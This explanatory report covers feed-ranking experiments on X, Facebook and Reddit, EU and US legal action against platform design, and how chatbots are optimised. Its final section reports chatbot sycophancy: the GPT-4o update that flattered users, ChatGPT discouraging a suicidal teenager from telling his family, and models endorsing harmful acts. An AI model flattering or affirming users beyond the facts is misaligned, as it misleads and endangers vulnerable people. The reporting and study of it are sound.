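| Users who began with the chronological feed | Kept it | Switched to ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% |
| Had a negative view of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% |
| Followed any conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% |

Turning on the ranked feed raised an index of all the questions about policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations. For people who began with the ranked feed, turning it off changed the index by 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither switch affected party loyalty or affective polarization.

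The most likely reason for the asymmetry is that people who switched to the ranked feed began to follow conservative activists, whose posts would still have appeared after a return to the chronological feed. The researchers compared what the two groups would have seen in the chronological feed at the end of the seven weeks, and found that posts by conservative accounts were 60 per cent more common for people who had used the ranked feed. Someone who had used the ranked feed for years would have had time to follow many such accounts, so removing the ranking for a few weeks would change little. The same could be true of the Facebook trial.

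Another possible explanation for the asymmetry is that people who had chosen the chronological feed, who were older, better educated and keener on news than the rest, react differently to the same posts. The asymmetry remained when the researchers reweighted the groups to match on such characteristics, but they could not rule out differences in personality. The main effect is also less certain than a sample of nearly 5,000 suggests, because it depends on about 1,200 people.

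The shift was towards conservative positions probably because of conditions on X in 2023. Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi, who thinks that the ranking promoted whatever drew most engagement, which was conservative content at the time. He says it could favour another side elsewhere. Gauthier and colleagues add that the effect may depend on the preferences of a platform's owner. They cannot separate the two explanations with their data.

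The more important finding for information quality is that the ranked feed showed less news. Between 600 and 800 participants ran a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed. News organisations supplied 26.7 per cent of posts in the chronological feed and 11.3 per cent in the ranked one. The share of posts by political activists was higher in the ranked feed, at 27.3 per cent compared with 21.5 per cent, and the share of entertainment posts increased even more. The average post in the ranked feed had nearly five times as many likes as the average post in the chronological feed. People in the chronological group had chosen to follow those news outlets, and the ranking hid much of what the outlets posted.

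### Moving hostile posts up or down

Ranked and chronological feeds differ in many ways at once, so comparing them cannot show which posts matter. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) varied exposure to only one type of post. Their browser extension sent each participant's X feed to a language model, which checked the posts for eight features such as hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation. Political posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile, and the extension moved them down the feed for some participants. Others saw extra hostile posts from their own political side. *Science* published the final version in 2025.

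The trial ran in the summer of 2024 and 1,256 people completed it. After three days without changes, the new ranking applied for a week. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). People who saw fewer hostile posts ended 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, with a 95 per cent range of 0.15 to 4.06. Those who saw more ended 2.48 degrees colder. The researchers compare each change to about three years of the long-term rise in American polarization, but both changes are small on a 100-degree scale, and nobody checked whether they lasted.

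Both ranges only just exclude zero, but the result is credible because the two experiments used separate groups and moved feelings in opposite directions by similar amounts. Three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their feed, so few could have guessed the result the researchers hoped for. People who were shown fewer hostile posts also felt less angry and sad while scrolling, though this difference had disappeared by the final survey.

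The intervention had no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts. Political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. X could perhaps have shown fewer hostile posts without losing much engagement. But a trial of this size could easily miss a loss of 1 or 2 per cent, which would matter to a company with hundreds of millions of users.

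### Bridging-based ranking

Whereas Piccardi's extension demoted bad posts, bridging-based ranking promotes posts that people from opposed groups are predicted to value. Suppose 80 per cent of left-wing users and 10 per cent of right-wing users would value post A, while 40 per cent of each would value post B. If the groups are the same size, ranking by the average would put A first, with 45 per cent against 40. A bridging system might instead multiply the two shares, which gives A 0.08 and B 0.16 and puts B first.

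X already uses a version of this to choose which notes to attach to misleading posts. Volunteers write the notes and rate one another's, and the system estimates each rating as

rating = *m* + *u* + *n* + *f* × *g*

Here *m* is the overall average, *u* is how generous the rater is, and *f* and *g* are the viewpoints of the rater and the note, which the system infers from who agrees with whom. *n* is the approval that a shared viewpoint does not explain, and X shows a note only if *n* is high enough. A note that one side likes and the other dislikes gets a large *g* and a small *n*. Stefan Wojcik and colleagues (2022) tested the system for Twitter and found that people who saw the chosen notes were less likely to reshare the posts they were attached to. However, a true note may not be shown because one side dislikes it.

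The largest test of such ideas in ordinary feeds is *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, a preprint by Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026). It covered 9,386 American users of Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025. Each person had either the platforms' usual feeds or one of five alternative rankings. A panel of judges chose three of the five from designs that outside teams entered in a competition.

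| Ranking | Change to the feed | Effect on affective polarization (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Promotes posts that show compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also demotes insults and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces political posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | Not significant |
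| Diverse Approval | Replaces political posts with ones that both parties should value | Not significant |
| Add News | Adds posts from 95 credible news sources | −0.044 |

Across all five rankings, polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th to about the 49th percentile. The gap between people's warmth towards the two parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt cooler towards their own party. The researchers had chosen ten main outcomes in advance and found significant effects on three. If the rankings had no effect, chance would produce about one significant result in every two such studies. Three significant results are therefore unlikely to be luck, but the effect on polarization only just met the usual threshold for significance and could be smaller than it appears.

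Daily use fell by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, but rose by about 19 on X. Facebook's ranking seems well adjusted to keep people on the site, whereas X could both reduce polarization and gain viewing time. However, Diverse Approval, the purest form of bridging, reduced time on X. Users also reported slightly worse experiences on average, mainly with Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Both added posts from unfamiliar accounts to people's feeds, and Challenging Stereotypes used them to replace political posts that people may have wanted.

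### Why the results differ

| Trial | Platform and year | Change | Effect on affective polarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Ranking off for three months | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X, 2023 | Ranking on or off for seven weeks | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues | X, 2024 | Hostile posts moved for one week | Other party rated 2.11 degrees warmer or 2.48 colder |
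| Stray and colleagues | Facebook, X and Reddit, 2024–25 | Five new rankings for up to six months | Gap between parties 1.5 degrees narrower |

The results on polarization conflict less than the headlines suggest. Nyhan's trial could rule out only effects above about 0.12 standard deviations, and the effects found in later trials were probably smaller than that. The trials also tested different changes. A chronological feed on X still contains many hostile posts, because people follow accounts that write them. Piccardi's extension removed 91 per cent of such posts from view, so it was much more likely to affect how people felt about the other party.

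An experiment's platform and year also affect its results. Facebook was suppressing inflammatory posts in late 2020, while X in 2023 had a new owner and different rules. People are more likely to use X than Facebook for politics, so X's ranking has more political posts to rearrange. Gauthier and colleagues also asked about news from the summer of 2023, and opinions about current news change more easily than party loyalties.

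All these trials are limited because they changed only some users' feeds. Each Facebook trial involved about one in 10,000 of the platform's American users, far too few for politicians or newspapers to notice, let alone write differently in response. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that randomised trials suit outcomes that each person experiences separately but are poorly suited to outcomes such as societal polarization, where people influence one another.

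*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026) reproduced part of that influence in the laboratory. Hundreds of participants chose articles from a ranked list and could then "highlight" the one they had clicked, much like pressing a like button. Their choices changed the order that later participants saw. Each click added 1 point to an article's popularity, and a highlight added up to 100 more.

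People with extreme views highlighted articles more often, so rewarding highlights gave them more influence over the list. As an invented example, if moderates highlight 5 per cent of the articles they click and extremists 15 per cent, a reward of 100 makes a moderate's click worth 6 points on average and an extremist's 16. Extreme articles then rise to the top, where moderates click on them too. When the experiment combined a strong reward for highlights with separate lists for left and right, people clicked on more extreme articles than they did with a neutral list. This supports the criticism of Facebook's heavy weights on comments and reshares, but the study measured clicks in an artificial setting and did not test whether anyone's opinions changed.

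Writers also adapt to a ranking over time, which trials with a fixed supply of posts don't measure. Stray and colleagues expect larger benefits if a platform applied their rankings to everyone, since politicians and journalists would then gain by being constructive. That is plausible, given that Polish and Spanish parties told Facebook they had become more negative to suit its formula. But the benefits could also be smaller, because once a classifier for compassion decides who gets an audience, publishers will learn to write posts that it scores as compassionate.

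### The evidence on what people know

The experiments provide strong evidence that engagement-based ranking changes what people see, and moderate evidence that it changed some political opinions on X in 2023. The evidence that it leaves people knowing less or believing more falsehoods is weak, because few trials measured knowledge and their results are mixed.

Removing reshares from Facebook feeds in 2020 reduced exposure to untrustworthy sources, but participants also knew less about the news afterwards. In 2018, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to deactivate their Facebook accounts for four weeks, and the participants became less polarized on political issues but also less well informed. In a larger trial before the 2020 election, leaving Facebook had no significant effect on overall knowledge, though a secondary analysis suggested that people knew less general news and possibly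 believed less of the misinformation circulating online. Facebook evidently gave many people real news along with the falsehoods, so reducing both can leave them worse informed.

Add News, a browser extension, filled up to 15 per cent of people's feeds with posts from reliable outlets, but Stray and colleagues found no significant effect on news knowledge. The extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones, so participants may have seen too few of the added posts to make a difference.

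A high position does not seem to make people trust a post more, at least in the short run. Chan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Effect*, showed 585 people screenshots of Reddit's popular page with the same ten posts in different positions. Moving a post from the top to the lower half cut the odds that people would choose to read it by about 40 per cent, but they rated it just as trustworthy and well made. Ranking may therefore affect knowledge mainly by changing what people read.

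X's demotion of news outlets is worrying for that reason. Gauthier and colleagues did not test what their participants knew, and someone who misses a report on X may read it elsewhere. The longer-term risk is that newspapers lose readers because platforms hide their posts, and then dismiss reporters. Everyone would lose that reporting, and no trial of individual feeds would detect the harm.

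## Courts and regulators act on platform design, 2022 to 2026

Until the early 2020s, platforms largely decided for themselves how to rank posts and keep people scrolling. The European Union then passed a law that makes the largest platforms responsible for risks their design creates, while American states and families sued platforms. Most of these actions concern children's health, and very few concern the quality of information, which is harder to turn into a legal claim.

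### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU adopted the Digital Services Act in October 2022. Its strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube have had to meet them since August 2023.

Under Article 34, a platform must assess every year the "systemic risks" that its design and algorithms create. These include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public debate, public health and minors. Article 35 requires the platform to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. This goes further than American environmental review, which allows an agency to cause damage once it has disclosed the damage. But the platform writes its own assessment and pays the outside auditors who check its compliance. The Act also sets no threshold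 for acceptable risk, so regulators and companies can easily disagree about whether a measure is enough.

A platform must also offer at least one version of each feed that does not use profiling, the automated analysis of a person's behaviour and characteristics. On TikTok, this version shows videos that are popular locally and worldwide. The personalised feed can remain the default, so the rule helps only people who find the setting and like the alternative feed. In the 2023 experiment on X, about a quarter of the American participants already used the chronological feed, which has its own tab beside the ranked one, and a setting hidden in a menu will probably attract fewer people.

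The Act also lets independent researchers apply, through a national regulator, for internal data on systemic risks. This route opened only in October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect. If it works, academics will depend less on a company's permission than they did in the 2020 election experiments. Platforms must separately give researchers access to public data. In December 2025 the European Commission, which enforces the Act against the largest platforms, fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing that access, in the first fine under the Act.

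### The Commission's findings on TikTok and Meta

In 2026 the Commission published preliminary findings against TikTok and Meta over features that hold people's attention. Before it rules, the Commission lets each company read the file and reply, and consults a board of national regulators. If it confirms a breach, it can fine the company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. For Meta, the maximum would be about $12 billion, based on its 2025 revenue.

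| Date | Service | Main objection | Changes the Commission wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February | TikTok | Infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations encourage compulsive use | Disable infinite scroll over time, add effective screen breaks, adapt the recommendations |
| 10 July | Instagram and Facebook | The same features, with time limits that users can easily dismiss | Turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add breaks, rank less by engagement |
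| 6 November | TikTok's "For You" feed | Repeated videos on subjects such as sadness and body image | Rely more on users' explicit choices, stop using viewing time as a signal |

The February findings in the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) fault TikTok for disregarding signs of compulsive use, including how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) makes similar objections to Meta. It adds that parental controls work only for parents who have the time and technical knowledge to use them.

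The November findings examine ranking in the most detail. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole" effect, in which watching one kind of video brings more of the same. Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny* explains that TikTok's algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to requests made with its "not interested" button. In an invented example, a feed gives a video one point for each minute it expects a user to watch, and subtracts half a point if she has pressed the button for that subject. If she has pressed it for weight loss, a weight-loss video she is expected to watch for two minutes scores 1.5 and still appears ahead of a cooking video she is expected to watch for one minute, which scores 1.

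YouTube turned to viewing time in 2012 to reduce clickbait. Without viewing time, TikTok would have to rely on likes, searches and ratings, which users provide much less often, so its recommendations would probably become less accurate for harmless tastes too. Ranking by stated preferences can also have side effects. When researchers tried it on Twitter, it removed most tweets from the other political side.

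TikTok said in February that it would challenge findings it called "categorically false" (Daher 2026, *TikTok to challenge “categorically false” DSA addictive design findings*). A company spokesperson called the November statements "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*. Some outside lawyers also have doubts, and Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis of the July findings contestable and sees the announcement as partly strategic and symbolic. The Digital Services Act lists changes to design and recommender systems as possible measures but does not prescribe any, so a court may have to decide how specific the Commission's demands can be. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, notes that the November findings also have implications for other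 large platforms with similar feeds.

### How American plaintiffs got round Section 230

The United States has no equivalent of the Digital Services Act, and for years Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 blocked most lawsuits against platforms. The section prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. If a video encourages a girl to starve herself, her parents may be able to sue whoever made it, but generally not the platform that hosted it.

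Plaintiffs avoided this by suing over the product. In 2021 a federal appeals court let parents sue Snap over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed. They said the filter had encouraged their sons to drive dangerously before a fatal crash. Their claim concerned Snap's design and did not depend on what anyone had posted.

In late 2023 two California judges applied this reasoning to social media but differed on which claims could proceed. Carolyn Kuhl, who oversees the cases in state court, let negligence claims proceed because the features allegedly cause compulsive use regardless of what the videos show. Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal cases, considered the features one by one. She allowed claims over weak parental controls and age checks, but held that Section 230 barred claims over endless feeds and recommendation algorithms.

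Platforms object that design and content cannot be separated. Infinite scroll would keep few people watching if the videos were dull, so a claim about scrolling is partly about the videos. This objection has force for recommendations, which exist to choose content, but much less for a missing age check or a notification sent at two in the morning.

Plaintiffs can also avoid Section 230 by accusing a company of deception, because the law protects the company from liability for other people's posts but not for its own statements about safety. The states used both approaches against Meta. On 10 August 2026 an appeals court dismissed Meta's Section 230 appeal and refused to delay the trial, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Celebrates Yet Another Court Order Denying Meta’s Attempt* (2026).

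### The verdicts against Meta

| Case | Date in 2026 | Legal ground | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young woman, Los Angeles | March | Negligence by Meta and YouTube | $6 million |
| New Mexico, child safety, jury | March | Misleading the public about safety | $375 million |
| New Mexico, child safety, judge | August | Public nuisance | $567 million |
| 47 states | August | Settlement over harm to children | Up to about $17 billion |
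| New Mexico, Facebook users | October | Misleading the public about privacy and content moderation | $25 billion |

The Los Angeles case was the first lawsuit over social media addiction to reach trial. Courts chose it and several others to test arguments that thousands of plaintiffs are making. Hindustan Times' *Meta reaches settlement in Mississippi teen’s social media addiction lawsuit* reports that the next two teenagers' cases ended in settlement or withdrawal. Meta settled another in October 2026, days before trial. These settlements pay plaintiffs sooner, but fewer juries examine the evidence as a result.

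In the first stage of New Mexico's child safety case against Meta, a jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law. The penalty was $375 million, the maximum of $5,000 for each violation. In the second stage, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled without a jury that Meta had created a public nuisance, a legal claim governments have traditionally used against polluters.

Both sides compared Meta to a polluting factory. KSL's *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico* quotes the judge's view that the harmful effects "do not stay contained by its platforms". He found that they imposed costs on families, schools, hospitals and the police, which makes them externalities. Meta argued that a court should make a polluting factory stop its emissions and repair the damage they caused, but should not close it or charge it for unrelated problems. It also denied that its apps had interfered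 with any public right comparable to the right to clean air or water.

The judge ordered stricter age checks and limited users under 18 to 90 hours a month, or three hours a day. CNA's *How could New Mexico's $567 million ruling change Meta?* reports that he refused to order changes to the algorithms, infinite scroll or autoplay. His order therefore limits how long teenagers use the product but leaves the design that holds their attention largely unchanged. Meta said it would appeal.

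### The settlement with the states

The trial of the other states' claims began in Oakland on 18 August 2026 and ended in a settlement eight days later. Judge Gonzalez Rogers approved it within hours, according to WYSO's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). Meta denies the allegations. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) gives the main terms for users under 18. Some of these terms become stricter if other platforms agree to similar terms.

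| Term | Meta alone | If other platforms join |
|---|---|---|
| Default daily limit | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| Default night block | Midnight to 6 am | 10 pm to 7 am |
| Total payment over ten years | About $12 billion | About $17 billion |

Only a parent can lift the time limits. Meta must also hide like counts, block notifications at night and during school hours, and ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. An independent auditor will have wide access to Meta's information and can take concerns directly to the attorneys general.

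According to The Korea Times' *Meta reaches $17 bil. settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026), the states receive about $5.3 billion of the money only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar protections and together pay a matching sum. Meta says that teenagers who face limits on one app move to another. If so, a company that acts alone is like a skipper who catches less while the rest of the fleet carries on. The condition gives the states a strong financial reason to press Meta's rivals to join, much as the ozone treaty's trade rules put pressure on countries outside it.

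Even the full sum, spread over ten years, would cost Meta less than 1 per cent of its 2025 revenue each year. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, calls the terms an improvement but notes that the non-personalised feed is only optional, though parents can make it the default. In the Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026), Katharina Kopp argues that Meta still makes nearly all its money by selling attention to advertisers. She is right about the business model, but a two-hour limit directly reduces the attention Meta can sell if parents leave it in place. Defaults like this one probably matter more than optional tools. At the trial, the states accused the head of Instagram of promoting an optional "Take a Break" feature that very few teenagers used.

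### Whether the platforms caused the harm

Meta's main defence is that teenage mental health has many causes and that children use many apps. According to the New Mexico court, young people had over twice as many episodes of major depression in 2022–23 as in 2013–14. Social media spread over that period, but there were other possible causes too, including the pandemic.

The Indian Express' *Why a US court ordered Meta to pay nearly $1 billion* describes an expert analysis which found that one in ten New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 had at least one mental-health concern that would not have existed without social media. That estimate covers every platform and depends on assumptions about how the same children would have fared without social media. The judge singled out Meta because its apps emphasise personal relationships, and teachers and psychiatrists testified that Instagram was the main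 source of the problems they saw.

Researchers outside the courts are more cautious. In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded that the published research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the population, though it found that some features could harm some young people. Exposure is hard to measure. Needleman could measure lead in a child's tooth, but time on Instagram is a less precise measure because an hour may be spent talking to friends or comparing oneself with models. Unhappy teenagers may also use their phones more, which would produce a correlation between use and unhappiness even if the apps did no harm.

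Experiments avoid that problem, but most have studied adults. In Allcott's 2018 study, leaving Facebook for four weeks improved people's reported well-being by about 0.09 standard deviations. The evidence therefore supports measures against plausible harms, such as lost sleep, better than it supports blaming Meta for most of the rise in depression.

Design rules may also burden speech. In 2024 the Supreme Court wrote that a platform engages in protected expression when it selects and orders posts by its own standards. The Court left open whether this covers algorithms that respond only to users' behaviour, so engagement-based ranking may have weaker protection than ranking by editorial judgment. California passed a law that year that would have required platforms to hide like counts from minors by default, but a federal appeals court blocked that requirement in 2025 on free-speech grounds.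 The states obtained the same change from Meta in a settlement. Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, told NPR that some of the settlement's terms would have been hard to obtain through legislation.

### Age limits

Some governments have chosen to keep younger children off social media altogether. Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required the main platforms to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from holding accounts. Companies that fail to do so can be fined up to A$49.5 million, but there are no fines for children or parents. In January 2026 the government said that platforms had removed access to about 4.7 million accounts.

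That number is evidence that companies acted, but some children had several accounts, and it does not show how many opened new ones or moved to apps outside the ban. It also does not measure the ban's effect on their health, which will be difficult to determine because the ban began throughout Australia on the same day, leaving no state for comparison. Researchers can compare children just under 16 with those just over it, but the two groups are often friends and classmates, so a change for one affects the other.

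Spain's prime minister announced a similar ban for under-16s in February 2026, according to Table.Media's *Commission accuses TikTok of addictive design* (2026). Such a ban depends on reliable age checks, which may require adults to prove their age too. Digital Watch's *Meta faces EU Digital Services Act breach finding over under-13 access* reports the Commission's preliminary finding that Meta does not effectively enforce its existing minimum age of 13.

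### The lack of a remedy for degraded information

New Mexico's second case against Meta comes closest to providing a remedy for degraded information. It grew out of the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy harvested the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. *Potential $219 billion penalty* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a jury found nearly 43.9 million violations of the state's consumer protection law. Judge Francis Mathew cited 26 deceptive statements about privacy, misinformation, hate speech and other matters, made over more than 11 years. He reduced the penalty from a maximum of about $219.5 billion to $25 billion, or about $570 per violation.

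The penalty is for what Meta said about its own conduct, so the state did not have to prove that Facebook had made anyone believe something false. It is a single sum, not divided between misinformation and privacy. Hendricks (2026), in *'No corporation is too powerful'*, reports Meta's objection that the state never showed that any New Mexican had seen, relied on or been harmed by the statements. Meta's chief legal officer called the lawsuit an attempt to impose a "tax on speech", according to IBTimes UK's *Meta Ordered To Pay Record $25 Billion in Cambridge Analytica-Linked Case*. Meta plans to appeal. Even if the penalty survives, a platform could avoid a similar one by promising less about how it handles false posts, and its users would be no better informed.

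Defamation law protects particular people and companies from falsehoods. In 2023 Fox News paid Dominion Voting Systems $787.5 million to settle a claim over false reports about the 2020 election. Dominion could sue because the reports named it, but viewers who believed them had no such claim. In 2012 the US Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, holding that false statements do not lose constitutional protection merely because they are false.

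Proving harm would be difficult even without these obstacles. Suppose a ranking change raises the share of adults who believe a false claim from 20 to 22 per cent. In a country of 100 million adults, the change has misled two million people, but they are only one in eleven of those who believe the claim. American civil courts normally require a plaintiff to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm, and no individual believer could do so with these figures alone. A state could sue over the total effect, as New Mexico did over mental health, but it would need good evidence of that effect, which the experiments on feeds have not provided. Some of them found that people who saw fewer false posts also learned less news.

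A court would also have to decide what counts as harm. Doctors diagnose depression using agreed criteria, but nobody has set a standard for how well informed a population should be. An order to improve the information in a feed would require someone to judge which posts are accurate or important, and a government could use that power against its critics.

The Digital Services Act avoids part of this problem, because regulators can act on risks to elections and public debate without first finding a victim. In December 2024 the Commission opened proceedings against TikTok over such risks after Romania's constitutional court annulled a presidential election. The Commission's 2026 findings on addictive design and rabbit holes, however, are based on risks to people's mental and physical well-being. The Act's data-access rules may do more for information quality at first, because they do not require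 anyone to rule on what is true and could let researchers measure effects that outsiders have not yet been able to see.

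## What AI systems are being optimised for, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and three years later 800 million people a week were using it. Because a chatbot writes its own answers rather than ranking other people's posts as a social media feed does, the measure it is optimised for affects what the text says. AI companies have trained chatbots partly on users' approval, and they track whether people return. Businesses that buy AI tools also set targets, usually for output.

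### How users' approval enters training

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, and needs further training to become a good assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this further training. The company trains the model on ideal responses written by people or existing models, then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and popular with users, and gives each a weight, much as Facebook weighted likes and comments.

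A common way to score popularity is to show people two answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict which one they will choose. Some people prefer an answer that agrees with them to one that corrects them, and the reward model learns this too. The result can be sycophancy, an AI model's tendency to agree with or flatter users beyond what the facts warrant. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a mathematical proof that this kind of training increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the high-scoring answers that the model already produces. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

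In an invented example, a user states a mistaken belief, and before training the model agrees 20 per cent of the time, which is odds of 1 to 4. People who compare the two answers prefer the agreeable one 60 per cent of the time, or odds of 3 to 2. In the standard mathematical description of this training,

new odds of agreeing = old odds × (3/2)ᵏ

where *k* is larger the harder training pushes for a high score and the less it holds the model to its original behaviour.

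| *k* | Share of answers that agree with the mistake |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 5 | 65% |
| 10 | 94% |

If raters slightly prefer answers that agree with the user, a model trained hard enough on their ratings will agree almost every time, unless other reward signals counteract the bias. Training normally includes such signals, for example one for accuracy, so much depends on how heavily each signal is weighted.

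### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such a signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The engineers also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and gave it more recent data.

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI engineers made many versions of a ChatGPT update, picked a handful that scored well on intelligence and safety, and compared them in A/B tests. The best performer was known internally as HH. According to four employees, users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back each day.

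A team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also tried HH and thought it felt off because it prolonged conversations too readily and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI's published guidelines prohibited sycophancy, but none of the company's release tests measured it, although its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. Managers weighed the good test results against the testers' impressions and released the update.

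The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists reported examples, including a reply that praised a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, and the rollback took about 24 hours.

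OpenAI admitted in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer account, it added that several changes had each looked beneficial but had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Employees told the Times that the company had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. These explanations are compatible, but OpenAI has not published the weight it gave each signal, so outsiders cannot tell how much the thumbs-up signal contributed. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that the company had not arranged independent checks of its corrections.

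The A/B test was unlikely to catch the fault because it measured much the same approval that had helped cause it. The testers noticed the fault because they judged the answers by a different standard. OpenAI has since promised to block a release on the basis of testers' judgments, even when the A/B results look good, and to add tests for sycophancy.

OpenAI restored a version from late March that, by the company's own account, was also too flattering. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT sycophantic. The company kept the March version because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

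### Daily users and "healthy engagement"

In early 2023, OpenAI began tracking how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who now runs the product, told the Times that this was controversial at first because researchers had cared about impressive demonstrations, not how many people used them. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure. A spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, described the company's aim as "healthy engagement" and said that return visits show ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". People often do return because it is useful, but they may also return for flattery, and a count of visits does not distinguish between these reasons.

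Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalised and three died. One of those who died was Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who killed himself in April 2025. ChatGPT had at times suggested that he call a crisis line, but it had also discouraged him from telling his family about his plans.

OpenAI later analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07 per cent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is 560,000 people. Many of them would have been ill without ChatGPT, so the estimate measures how many vulnerable people use the product, not how many it harms.

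For a study, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely people may use it more, so this does not show that heavy use caused the worse outcomes.

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less flattering and more likely to challenge delusions. The campaign group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. Some users complained that GPT-5 was cold. In October Turley told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users and that the company faced its strongest competition yet. One goal in an accompanying memo was to increase daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

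OpenAI could meet its target for daily users without flattering them, for example by giving more accurate answers. But it set that target when it believed a safer product was less popular, and Facebook had already shown that an engagement target can limit what a company does about harms it knows of.

### What flattering advice does

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines whether sycophancy affects ordinary users. The researchers gave 11,587 prompts to 11 models and counted how often each model endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

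| Type of prompt | How often models endorsed the action |
|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 48% more than people did |
| Disputes in which Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong | 51% of cases |
| Statements about deceptive, illegal or otherwise harmful acts | 47% of cases |

The study's main result is that models affirmed users 49 per cent more often than people did. This appears to be a difference in percentage points, because the chart for general advice shows each model's distance from a human rate of 39 per cent. If so, the models endorsed the user in about 87 per cent of general advice answers.

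The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of four disputes and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about 25 per cent more "in the right" and were 10 per cent less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. Telling people that the advice came from an AI model did not weaken the effect, and neither did making its tone less warm.

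Participants also rated the sycophantic answers 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality and were 13 per cent more willing to use the sycophantic model again. A company that chooses between models by user ratings or return visits would therefore tend to choose the sycophantic one, which makes people less willing to apologise.

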